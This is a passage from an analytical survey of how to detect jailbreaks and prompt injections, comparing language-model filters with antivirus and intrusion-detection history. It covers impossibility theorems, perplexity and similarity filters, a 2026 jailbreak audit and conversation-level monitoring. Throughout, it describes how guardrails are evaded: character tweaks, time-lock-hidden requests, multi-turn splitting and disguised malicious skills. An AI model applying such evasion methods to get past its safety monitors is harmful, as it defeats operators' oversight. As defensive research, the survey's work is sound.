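The school could try to fix its rule by adding conditions, for instance that "write" and "essay" occur close together and that "how do I" does not occur. Security tools have long had languages for expressing such combinations. Cisco's *Rule Anatomy* describes the two parts of a rule in Snort, a widely used network intrusion detector. The header specifies the protocol, the addresses and ports at either end, and the direction of the traffic. The options specify the patterns to look for and the part of the packet to search. A pattern can be a regular expression, and according to *pcre*, the Snort manual page for the regular expression option, a rule can also require that the expression be absent.

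YARA does the same for files. A rule lists strings and a condition, such as that any or all of them must appear in the file. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues illustrate this with a joke rule against a "Time-Wasting Virus", which flags any file that contains "Just one more coffee" or either of two other strings. The rule would flag a friendly email that used one of these phrases, but if it required all three, it would rarely flag anything.

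A badly written combination can run slowly as well as raise false alarms. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues ran widely shared YARA rules on collections of malware and ordinary software. One rule, meant to spot data encoded as letters and digits, used a loose regular expression, took 45.7 seconds and raised 1,337 false alarms. Another, which looked for specific bytes in a specific section of a program, took 17.5 seconds and raised none. An automatic checker of rule quality had given the shared rules an average of 99 out of 100 because it checked only how they were written.

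Well-written rules can keep working for years. Teuwen and Zambon (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, studied a company that monitors other organisations' networks with about 290,000 rules in a format much like Snort's. Over 390 days, the rules raised some 30 million alerts at two customers and helped detect 42 incidents. Excluding rules that the company treats as background information, only 791 fired, and a small minority of those caused most of the wasted work. One noisy rule looks for the default label that programs written in Go attach to web requests. Some malware keeps that label, but so do harmless applications.

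One of the best rules, from 2014, describes the general form of the random-looking web addresses that a family of malware called Zeus used to generate. It alerts only after several failed lookups of such an address. Years later it caught a different infection that generated addresses in a similar way. The pattern is fairly loose, but requiring repeated failures keeps false alarms down. Teuwen and Zambon nevertheless found that, on the whole, rules that match a more general characteristic create more unnecessary work for analysts.

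*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) studies a filter for models connected to outside tools. The filter's rule layer has 93 regular expressions. Before applying them, it replaces look-alike characters and undoes common encodings so that the patterns are matched against plain text. It ignores weak signals when a prompt contains common programming words, such as "debug". This exception spares many programmers a false alarm, but attackers can use the same words.

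### Signatures for code that a model rewrites

In *The Infinite Mutation Engine*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (May 2026) found that stored patterns remain useful even though a malware author can now have a language model write the same program afresh for every victim. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write a file-stealing program 200 times. Each run had four stages, which produced separate modules to find files, encrypt them and send them away, and a script to join the modules together. In half of the runs, they also told the model to make each version different from earlier ones. Any two encryption modules from those runs differed in at least a quarter of their structure.

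The researchers then looked for short code sequences shared by many versions, which could serve as signatures. In the sending and joining stages, one signature was enough to catch every sample, whether or not they had asked the model for variety. The other stages needed at most two, except encryption, which needed three when they had not asked for variety.

The signatures worked because the modules had to fit together. The joining script loads each module by a fixed file name and calls its functions by fixed names, and the model left those names alone while it rewrote the code around them. Hortea and colleagues warn that a program generated in one piece would have no such names to match. They also derived the signatures from the same samples they then counted as caught. To limit false alarms, they excluded sequences containing only standard programming-language terms, which is a weaker safeguard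 than testing the signatures on harmless programs.

A signature for prompts would have to match their meaning, because a prompt has no fixed names and only its meaning stays roughly the same when someone rewrites it.

### Similarity to stored examples

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The school could store the embedding of its forbidden request and flag any prompt whose embedding is close to it. That should catch "Compose a paper about Macbeth for me to hand in", even though it shares few words with the stored request. It might also catch "Mark my essay on Macbeth", which is harmless. This method takes more computation than a text rule, because a model has to compute an embedding for every prompt, but it doesn't require training a new classifier.

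Embeddings can place rewritten versions of an attack close together. When Hortea and colleagues asked for variety, the 100 versions of each of the three modules formed a single cluster, however different the code looked. They consider this a problem for analysts who want to tell variants apart, but it would help a filter that only has to match new variants to a known one, provided harmless programs do not fall in the same cluster.

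In April 2026, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested how well this works for prompts in several languages. Their library, or codebook, held 13,811 unsafe English prompts from a public dataset. For each new prompt *x*, the detector computes the embedding *f*(*x*) and takes its similarity to the nearest entry *c* in the library *C*:

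*s*(*x*) = max over *c* in *C* of *f*(*x*) · *c*

All embeddings have length 1, so this product is 1 if two embeddings are identical and smaller the more they differ. The detector flags the prompt if *s*(*x*) reaches the threshold. The researchers tested it on four datasets, in English and in machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table gives the share of attacks the detector caught with their main embedding model at a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

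| Test prompts | English | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the library | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Another prompt-injection dataset | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translating the attacks had a limited effect on detection. On the second dataset, whose attacks mostly follow standard forms, the detector still caught around four in five after translation using a library of only English entries, which no text rule could do.

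Differences between the datasets mattered far more. Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 contains many kinds of unsafe request, and detection on it fell to between 3.3% and 6.4%. Two other embedding models also did poorly, at 1.7% to 7.3%. Detection probably failed partly because the prompts were compared with a library of jailbreaks but were not jailbreaks themselves. Corll had a similar problem with prompts from JailbreakBench, which were direct requests for harmful content and made no attempt to take control of the model. Because they were treated as prompt injections, two classifiers at first seemed to be missing most injections. An operator would still want to stop such requests, but would first have to store examples of them.

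That explanation does not apply to the first row of the table, where the attacks came from the same dataset as the library and were in the same language, yet the detector caught only a quarter of them. Harmless prompts in that dataset evidently lie close to the stored attacks too, so a threshold high enough to limit false alarms is also too high to catch most of the attacks. Even a false-positive rate of 1% is far too high for a busy service.

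Alanova and colleagues also put the filter in front of three language models and counted successful jailbreaks. The filter reduced them by an average of 96% on the first dataset and 19% on Aegis 2.0. The 96% almost certainly reflects a looser threshold, because about three-quarters of the attacks in the first dataset get past the filter at the strict threshold.

A prompt's score depends only on the nearest library entry, so adding an entry can raise the score but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, a larger library catches at least as many attacks but also flags at least as many harmless prompts. In a test on the English prompts of the first dataset, using the whole library instead of a quarter of it raised detection from 94.8% to 98.1% and the false-positive rate from 63% to 80%. An operator who keeps adding jailbreaks will eventually have to raise the threshold to keep the false-positive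 rate steady, and may then miss variations that older entries used to catch.

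## Why variants escape stored patterns

An operator can store every jailbreak it discovers, but each entry catches only that attack and others that closely resemble it. A polymorphic attack changes its appearance with each use but keeps its effect. Virus writers adopted polymorphism to evade scanners that searched for fixed strings of bytes. Researchers have since proved that no detector can be perfect and measured how far commercial ones fall short.

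### Proofs that no virus detector is perfect

In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a possibly changed copy of itself. He then proved that no program can tell every virus from every harmless program.

No virus detector can be perfect, because a virus writer can build any detector into a new program that uses it to check itself. The program then infects other files if the detector labels it harmless and infects nothing if the detector labels it a virus, so the detector is wrong in both cases.

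A similar argument shows that no test can always tell whether two programs are variants of one virus. Watching what a program does doesn't make perfect detection possible either. Under Cohen's definition, a compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs, counts as a virus if it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on its input, so a detector would have to recognise those inputs by their appearance, which Cohen had already shown to be impossible in general.

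The proof allows for imperfect detectors, since any given virus can be caught by some detector even though no detector catches every virus. Cohen's example virus marked infected files with the number 1234567. A scanner could find it by looking for that number, but would miss it if the virus writer dropped a digit. Cohen suggested tolerating some false alarms and misses to catch a large number of viruses.

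Real scanners also have an easier job than Cohen's imaginary one, because they look for known viruses of limited length on a known type of computer. In 2003 the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis proved that even this job is hard if the viruses mutate and the scanner must never make a mistake. He linked virus detection to the satisfiability problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a formula about several statements can be made true by some combination of true and false statements. Thirty statements allow more than a billion combinations, and no known method solves every case quickly.

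The virus in Spinellis's proof has three parts: a copying rule that contains the formula, a counter that starts at zero, and a marker that starts at "false". Each new generation uses the counter to pick a combination, tests it, changes the marker to "true" if the formula holds, and adds one to the counter. Once the marker is "true", it stays that way.

For the formula "A or B is true, and A is false", the first generation tries making both false and the second makes only A true, and both fail. The third makes only B true, which works, so the marker changes to "true". The fourth makes both true, which fails, but the marker stays "true". A reliable detector should therefore recognise a file with the marker at "true" and the counter at four as a descendant of the original virus. If no combination had worked, no descendant would ever have had that marker. Anyone with a fast and perfectly reliable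 detector could therefore use it to solve any satisfiability puzzle.

Spinellis also pointed out that a scanner could easily avoid the difficulty by flagging every file that contains this copying rule, whatever the values of the marker and counter. It would sometimes flag a file that the virus could never have produced, but ordinary files don't contain the rule, so users would probably tolerate the mistakes. The scan would take time proportional to the length of the file.

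He left open whether mutation would eventually mean that scanners either flag many legitimate files or miss real viruses. Short patterns are especially likely to match by accident. Spinellis estimated that a disk with 18 gigabytes of compressed music probably contains any given four-byte pattern. The similarity filter that Alanova and colleagues tested shows that prompt filters already have this tradeoff between false alarms and missed attacks.

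### How antivirus products coped with variants

Commercial virus scanners were easy to evade in 2004. In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) took eight viruses written in Visual Basic and confirmed that products from Norton, Sophos and McAfee detected all of them. They then used a program to make between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus, applying random changes that left its behaviour intact. The scanners did fairly well when the changes only renamed variables, but they generally missed far more variants when the changes rearranged or encoded the code.

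Christodorescu and Jha also identified the parts of each virus that the scanners matched. For four of the viruses, the table gives how much of the virus the signature covered and then the share of variants the scanner missed.

| Scanner | Anna Kournikova | Melissa | Lucky2 | Yovp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norton | 3% / 12% | 100% / 87% | 6% / 85% | 7% / 56% |
| Sophos | 41% / 12% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
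| McAfee | 100% / 75% | 23% / 5% | 22% / 53% | 20% / 38% |

Scanners missed an average of 92% of variants when the signature covered the whole virus, and 37% otherwise. Even with a one-line signature for Lucky2, Norton missed 85% of its variants. Signatures can also flag harmless text. While the two researchers were editing their paper, the antivirus program on one of their computers mistook the section listing the signatures for a virus and quarantined the document.

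Researchers recovered virus scanners' signatures without seeing the scanners' code, using only the verdicts on altered copies of each virus. If a signature has *k* statements and the virus has *n*, the number of trials grows at most in proportion to *k* log *n*. Finding a one-line signature in a thousand-line program would take about ten or twenty trials. Someone probing a hosted model's filter gets similar information from each refusal.

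Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues (2005), in *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, argued that pattern matching fails because it compares symbols and ignores what the instructions do. They designed a detector that accounts for the meaning of instructions, so a program should still match if it is rewritten without changing what it does.

This makes a virus writer's job harder, but not impossible. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda altered three worms, programs that spread by themselves across networks. Afterward, a detector that read the code without running it could no longer compute certain numbers, such as the address of the next instruction. In one version, those numbers depended on satisfiability puzzles, so computing them exactly was as hard, in the worst case, as the problem Spinellis had used.

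Two of the four commercial scanners in the test then missed all three worms, and the other two missed one each. Those two did better because they also matched data that the researchers had left unchanged, but changing a few bytes of that data evaded them too. A research detector that looked for a typical sequence of malicious operations, rather than particular bytes, missed all three worms.

The puzzles were probably less of an obstacle than their worst-case difficulty suggests. Most examples of a hard problem can still be easy, and later researchers found shortcuts that usually defeated this type of disguise. But a commercial scanner has to check thousands of files quickly, and Moser and colleagues found that even their simpler disguise, without the puzzles, evaded the detectors.

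Intrusion detectors had similar trouble with shellcode, a small piece of machine code that an attacker sends to take control of a vulnerable program. Polymorphic shellcode arrives scrambled, with a short routine that unscrambles it. The scrambled part differs every time, so defenders hoped to recognise the routine instead. Song, Locasto and colleagues analysed how much such code can vary in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007). *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode for Signature Detection*, a version of the same study, concludes from measurements of these routines that modelling the whole class of self-modifying code is probably intractable.

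The scanner tests used few viruses, and the products are now about two decades old, so the percentages are weak evidence about antivirus software in 2026. The tests do show that a product could detect every original and still miss most variants, and that buyers could not have discovered this by testing the originals.

### When a filter and a model read differently

In 1998 Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham described a weakness in network intrusion detectors that extra signatures could not fix. These detectors inspect packets on their way to another computer and must predict how that computer will interpret them. Computers handle ambiguous packets differently, so the detector may reconstruct a different message from the one the destination receives. The attack then reaches its target without appearing in the detector's version of the message. In general, a monitor fails when it interprets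 the input differently from the system it protects.

Christodorescu and Jha found that some virus scanners' signatures distinguished between capital and small letters in Visual Basic keywords, although the language itself does not. Changing the case of one letter stopped the scanner from recognising the virus but left the virus working.

A filter for a language model is especially prone to this problem because it has to be cheap to run and is therefore usually much smaller than the model it protects. The model may handle languages and notations that the filter handles badly, follow hints that the filter cannot interpret, or process all of a document that the filter truncates. Adding stored examples won't help if the filter misinterprets the prompt before comparing it with them. Replacing the main model with a more capable one can widen the gap, so operators should retest the filter after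 every upgrade, even if the filter itself hasn't changed.

An operator can catch more variants by converting text to a standard form before matching it against the stored patterns, as the filter with 93 regular expressions does, but this only works for variations the developers anticipated.

Scanners for coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, have the same weakness. These agents can install skills, which are add-on packages of written instructions and scripts. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine scanners that check skills before installation. To save money or avoid false alarms, all nine skipped some material that an agent could still use.

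The researchers then disguised 1,613 malicious skills from a public archive and tested them on eight scanners. With the more drastic of two approaches, over 90% of the disguised skills got past each scanner. In a separate test with the milder approach, the detection rate of the best scanner that judged skills without running them fell from 99% to 10%. The simulated attackers could read the scanners' public rules and check each change against the scanner before making the next. An attacker who has to probe a filter on an operator's own servers can do neither, but if the operator uses a freely downloadable classifier without changing it, the attacker can practise on an identical copy.

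### Impossibility theorems for language models

Some researchers argue that filters for language models face limits as basic as the one Cohen found for viruses. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish rules about wording, such as a ban on certain slurs, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for crime. They present two limits on filters that enforce rules about meaning.

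One argument about the limits of filtering applies to requests and answers that contain programs. It relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. No filter can therefore always tell whether a piece of code would do something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not technically apply to real computers, because it covers only idealised ones with unlimited memory.

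Their other result does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can transform its answer in any reversible way the user describes, and that a transformed answer is as forbidden as the original if the recipient knows how to reverse the transformation.

If the rules permit some outputs and forbid others, a code could swap any permitted output with a forbidden one. The user might know this code, so the permitted output could be the forbidden one in disguise, and the filter has to forbid it as well. The same reasoning applies to every permitted output, so the filter must allow everything or nothing.

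Two friends could agree that "The weather is lovely" means "The surprise party starts at eight". Nobody who reads only that sentence can discover the second meaning, and a ban on every sentence that might have one would prohibit all conversation.

Friends can agree on a code that disguises a message as a remark about the weather because they already know what they want to say. A user who wants a forbidden answer does not yet know it, so they cannot devise a code that disguises that particular answer in this way. They need a general transformation that works on any answer, and the result will often look strange. A filter can block output it cannot interpret, although this will inconvenience some people with good reasons for wanting such output.

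The theorem also assumes a filter that sees only the output. Glukhov and colleagues note that it does not apply to filters that read the prompt and the answer together, and they did not consider methods that read the model's internal states. Sharma and colleagues used information that the theorem leaves out when they trained their input classifier to block requests for unreadable answers.

On the other hand, one of its assumptions, that models can follow elaborate instructions accurately, has become more realistic. Models often made mistakes with such instructions in 2023, but Glukhov and colleagues expected tools for running code to fix this. Many deployed models now have these tools.

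Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, an attacker can easily produce disguised harmful prompts that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. The proof assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough and that time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can read, but only after a long calculation that extra computers cannot speed up. The one used in the proof is based on the function

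*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two large prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square *r*, square the result, and so on, *t* times in a row. The attacker chooses *t* so that the model has time to finish and the filter does not.

In the proof, the puzzle hides a harmful request inside a prompt that looks ordinary, and the model recovers the request and obeys it. Ball and colleagues had to construct a model that does this, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They proved that a fast filter cannot protect every possible model, but one might still protect the models that companies deploy. The proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce a model that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles.

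Another of the paper's theorems shows that the filter fails even with far more computing time, but the theorem assumes that the model shares a secret key with the attacker. This could matter if someone had tampered with the model's training, but an ordinary chatbot user has no such key.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that read a model's answers. For any model, they construct an altered version and a matching definition of harm such that no efficient filter can pick out the harmful answers, even if it has more computing power than the model. This matters only where harm is difficult to judge from the answer itself. Their example is a complicated business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. An openly written phishing email is easy to recognise as harmful, and they agree that output filters are trivial to build for such cases.

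Ball and colleagues defend the use of contrived examples by citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The thief exploited a flaw that had once looked artificial. This is a fair warning against ignoring theoretical weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many of them lead to real attacks.

They assume that the filter is weaker than the model, which is true of most filters in use. They argue that a filter as powerful as the model would be pointless, because people could use it in place of the model and would still have to make sure it was safe. That makes sense if the operator doesn't trust the model. But an operator that largely trusts its model and worries about its users can use a second copy to judge the conversation, at roughly double the cost. A cascade costs less, but its fast first filter still has to flag the suspicious prompts.

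None of these theorems gives an error rate. They all hold whether a filter stops 99% of the people who try to misuse a model or almost none of them.

### Disguised prompts against real filters

Tests on real filters show that disguised attacks often get through. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tried to disguise attacks from six detectors, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, Meta's Prompt Guard, Nvidia's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect, Vijil's prompt-injection detector and models from ProtectAI. According to Mindgard's *Bypassing LLM guardrails*, the researchers used 20 methods, which in some cases evaded a detector 100% of the time. Most of the detectors very often missed attacks in which only individual characters had been changed, though the language model could still understand the prompts.

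A filter can therefore do well on known attacks and badly on disguised ones. A ProtectAI classifier caught most injections in Shire and Kim's test, but nobody in that test altered prompts in response to its output. The 100% figure describes the most successful combinations of method and detector, not the average loss of detection, and it does not measure how often real attackers use those methods. Four of the five researchers work for Mindgard, an AI security company with an interest in showing that filters need testing.

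*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined a wider range of published defences and likewise found that success against a fixed set of attacks is a poor predictor of success against attackers who adapt.

How well an attacker can adapt depends on what they can observe and how often they can try. The operator of a hosted filter can slow adaptation by limiting attempts and revealing less about why the filter refused a prompt. These limits affect people who develop new attacks much more than people who copy one that already works. An operator needs separate tests for the two groups, because a fixed collection of known jailbreaks mostly tests protection against copying.

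### Detecting what an attack does

An attack still has to work after it is disguised, which limits how an attacker can change it. Disguising a program can also make it larger, slower or less reliable. In tests by Moser and colleagues, the simpler method of disguise increased the code size of Linux programs by 237% on average and made a set of demanding programs run about 50% slower. Eleven of 774 Linux programs crashed after the changes. The disguised Windows calculator still gave correct answers but crashed when asked to divide by zero.

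Those drawbacks would hardly deter a virus writer, whose program runs on someone else's computer. Ji and colleagues found even smaller drawbacks for disguised skills, with no statistically detectable loss of usefulness when two commercial agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, used them. Disguising a prompt may have larger drawbacks, because the model has to interpret the disguise as well as answer the question, which can make its answers worse.

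A variant must keep the original's effect, so defenders can look for that effect. Antivirus companies kept their signatures and added tools that watch what a program does when it runs. Moser and colleagues recommended the same approach, since most of their disguises stop working once the code runs.

The approach even worked on polymorphic shellcode, whose appearance Song and colleagues thought nearly impossible to model. In *Network-Level Polymorphic Shellcode Detection Using Emulation* (2006), Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos proposed running network traffic on a simulated processor as if it were a program. Markatos explains in his slides that random data run this way usually crashes after a few instructions, while polymorphic shellcode keeps running, finds its own position in memory and repeatedly refers to its own bytes as it unscrambles itself.

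Between April 2007 and October 2008, the system detected about 1.2 million attacks to or from real computers on three national research networks and one educational network in Greece. This count excludes any attacks the system missed.

Ji and colleagues built an auditor that runs each skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and tracks where sensitive data goes. The auditor detected 97% of 150 malicious skills, with a 2% false-positive rate. It detected 87% of malicious skills collected from the real world, and disguising them made little difference.

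A 2% false-positive rate may be acceptable here, though it would be far too high for screening ten million conversations a day. Suppose a marketplace offers 40,000 skills, of which 300 are malicious. At a detection rate of 87%, the auditor would flag 261 malicious skills and 794 harmless ones, so about a quarter of its flags would be correct. People could review those 1,055 skills, especially since each one needs checking only when it is new or has changed.

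Cohen's proof also limits behavioural detection, and he warned that a virus writer who knows the threshold for suspicious activity can keep the virus below it. Attackers can also try to imitate ordinary use.

For a language model, the equivalent of running a suspicious program is letting the model respond and examining the result before it can do harm. This suits prompt injection because hidden instructions to steal a file may take any form, but the theft succeeds only if the model sends the file somewhere, and the software around the model can check or forbid that action. It is less useful against a jailbreak that asks for information, because the operator can observe only the answer, and the harm comes later, when the user acts on it.

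## Flagging unusual prompts and conversations

An anomaly monitor can catch attacks that don't resemble any stored pattern, but only if they look unusual, and many jailbreaks are written in fluent, ordinary English.

### Fitting a model and setting a threshold

Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that answers questions about loans and opening hours. The staff count the questions for several months and find an average of 200 an hour, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 20. Those two numbers are a simple model of normal traffic. The monitor then scores each new hour by how many standard deviations its count *x* lies above the average:

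score = (*x* − 200) ÷ 20

An hour with 230 questions scores 1.5, and an hour with 400 scores 10. The staff then choose a threshold. If the hourly counts followed a bell curve, a threshold of 3 would cause a false alarm about once in 740 hours, or once a month. Real counts are less regular, and the alarm might go off every afternoon in the week before school exams.

More elaborate monitors follow the same steps. For example, a monitor might represent each prompt as an embedding and score it by its distance from the nearest harmless prompts.

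An operator can set the threshold without seeing any attacks, by finding the score that only 1% of harmless prompts exceed. This keeps the false-positive rate at 1% as long as the traffic stays the same, but the true-positive rate remains unknown because it depends on how attacks score. If the traffic used for fitting contained unnoticed misuse, the monitor will treat similar misuse as normal.

### Why network defenders seldom relied on it

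In their 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detection was so rare in working networks after more than twenty years of research. They attributed this to features of the problem more than to any particular algorithm.

Errors do far more harm in intrusion detection than in most uses of machine learning. A wrong book recommendation does an online shop almost no harm, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous. Normal traffic also varies greatly, even on one network. The amount of data and the mix of programs can change within minutes for harmless reasons, although totals over hours or days are steadier.

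Sommer and Paxson also describe a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what an analyst needs to know. A detector can report that a computer has started sending an unusual kind of packet, but the analyst needs to know whether someone has broken in or a colleague has installed new software.

Finally, researchers had little good data to test on, because companies rarely share records of their traffic. Many relied on 1998 and 1999 simulations of a military network. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan showed in 2003 that many attack packets in the 1999 simulation differed from harmless ones in a routine counter unrelated to the attacks, so a detector could do well by checking that counter.

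Varied input and the semantic gap are probably bigger problems for a general chatbot. Its users paste in error logs, write poems and switch languages mid-sentence. A page of chess notation is unusual but harmless, while a fraudster's request for a polite letter to a bank customer may look like thousands of legitimate requests. Sommer and Paxson advised defenders to keep a detector's task narrow, which is easier for products like the library's chatbot. A monitor there could easily flag a chemistry question, but the flag would only mean that the question was off topic.

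### Attacks that imitate normal traffic

Attackers can also deliberately make an attack look normal. Wagner and Soto's *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) gave the name "mimicry attack" to an intrusion disguised to avoid detection. They developed a framework for judging how well monitors that watch activity on a single computer resist such attacks, and used it to defeat one published system.

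Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, did the same for network traffic. Existing polymorphic attacks evaded signatures but still didn't look like normal traffic, so anomaly monitors defended well against them. The researchers adjusted the attacks until their statistics matched those of normal traffic. The adjusted attacks evaded PAYL, a monitor that checks how often each byte value occurs.

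These attacks took expertise because the attacker had to make working code fit a statistical profile. Imitating a normal prompt takes much less expertise, since anyone who can write a clear paragraph produces text with ordinary statistics.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and researchers have used it as an anomaly score for prompts since at least 2023. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, the formula is:

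PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁))

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all *n* tokens. Suppose the model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text. Their product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. This means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the last token had a probability of 1/1,000 instead, the perplexity would be 20.

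One surprising token can therefore greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example measured with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, and changing "good" to "bad" raises it to 237. Misspelling "good" with an extra *d* raises it to 1,045, although the meaning stays the same.

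In 2023 researchers published a program that searched for strings of tokens that made models comply with forbidden requests when added to them. Most of these strings looked like gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used the program to make 1,407 prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200 except some that still contained the program's starting string.

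Alon and Kamfonas compared the perplexity of machine-made attacks with that of about 175,000 ordinary prompts, some of which scored ten times higher than the attacks. The high-scoring ordinary prompts included program code, mathematics, misspellings, languages other than English and very short phrases. Length helped separate the two groups because the attacks were long and many of the harmless prompts with the highest perplexity were short. A small classifier that used both perplexity and length caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

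Attackers can also set the search program to prefer predictable strings. According to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), such strings almost always got past a filter that averaged over the whole prompt. Only 20% got past a windowed filter, which scores short stretches separately so that ordinary text around a strange passage cannot mask it. The paper still calls perplexity filtering alone "heavy-handed", and Alon and Kamfonas reported that it rejected roughly 7% of the harmless prompts in one collection.

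*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about Google's models, reports the same pattern for planted instructions. Perplexity filtering worked extremely well on unreadable strings but poorly on readable ones. The filter adds little computation because a model can produce the necessary probabilities while it processes the prompt.

### The audit of August 2026

By 2026 there was little doubt that a perplexity filter would miss some readable jailbreaks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested how many it would miss among prompts in public circulation. The audit used 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit, Discord and GitHub. It ran them on six publicly downloadable models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and tested six defences that screen or alter the input, producing 13,800 records.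 A safety classifier judged whether each response was a successful jailbreak, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down what each defence assumes about attacks and predicted how it would fail if that assumption were false. They did not adapt prompts to the defences, so the test was easier than facing a determined attacker.

The table gives the average success rate of single-prompt attacks across the six models.

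| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes the end of the prompt and checks the remainder | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven copies | 10.7% |
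| Semantic smoothing | Rewrites the prompt seven times and takes a vote | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable text | 11.5% |

Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 100 prompts and six models, and it flagged nothing. Of the 3,000 resulting records, 346 were successful jailbreaks, although the same prompts recur at each threshold, so these were not 346 different attacks. The jailbreaks were at least as predictable as harmless text, so no threshold could have caught them without also flagging most harmless prompts.

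The other defences failed for related reasons. Erase-and-Check is designed for prompts whose harmful part is at the end, so that deleting it exposes the plain request. Deleting 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt did not change the attack's success rate, because the meaning was spread across the whole prompt. Rewriting the prompt also failed, because a faithful rewrite keeps the harmful request.

Without any defence, four of the models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The choice of model therefore mattered much more than the choice of defence. Pratap and colleagues also argue that defences can make a model less safe, because attacks succeeded more often than against the undefended model in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence. The perplexity results cast doubt on this, because Gemma's attack success rate rose from 0% to 5% with a filter that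 never flagged a prompt, and a filter cannot make a model comply. Differences of a few percentage points are probably noise. The largest increase, from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, is less likely to be chance, but one or two of 30 comparisons should look significant by luck.

### Adding up evidence over a conversation

The sixth defence in the audit watches whole conversations. A user can split a harmful task into several innocent-looking questions, so a monitor may need to combine weak evidence from many turns. The cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is a standard way to do this:

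*G*ᵢ = max(0, *G*ᵢ₋₁ + *l*ᵢ), starting from *G*₀ = 0

In the audit, *l*ᵢ is the evidence from turn *i*, calculated as the logarithm of how many times as common that turn's harmfulness score is in attacks as in harmless conversations. A value of 0.8 means the score is about 2.2 times as common in attacks, and a negative value means it is more common in harmless conversations. The monitor raises an alarm when *G*, the running total of these values, reaches a threshold.

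The table shows two imaginary five-turn conversations with a threshold of 2.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A, evidence *l* | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Conversation A, total *G* | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Conversation B, evidence *l* | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Conversation B, total *G* | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Conversation A triggers the alarm at the fifth turn, although none of its turns would have triggered it alone. The total never drops below zero, so a user cannot offset a harmful question by asking fifty harmless ones first. Conversation B never comes close to the threshold. It could be harmless, or it could be an attack in which every turn looks harmless.

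Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 four-turn conversations of this kind, 1,000 on each model. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all the single-prompt attacks, but splitting up the task produced a jailbreak in 75.7% of its conversations. Across all six models, 2,526 conversations ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor flagged 306 of them (12.1%).

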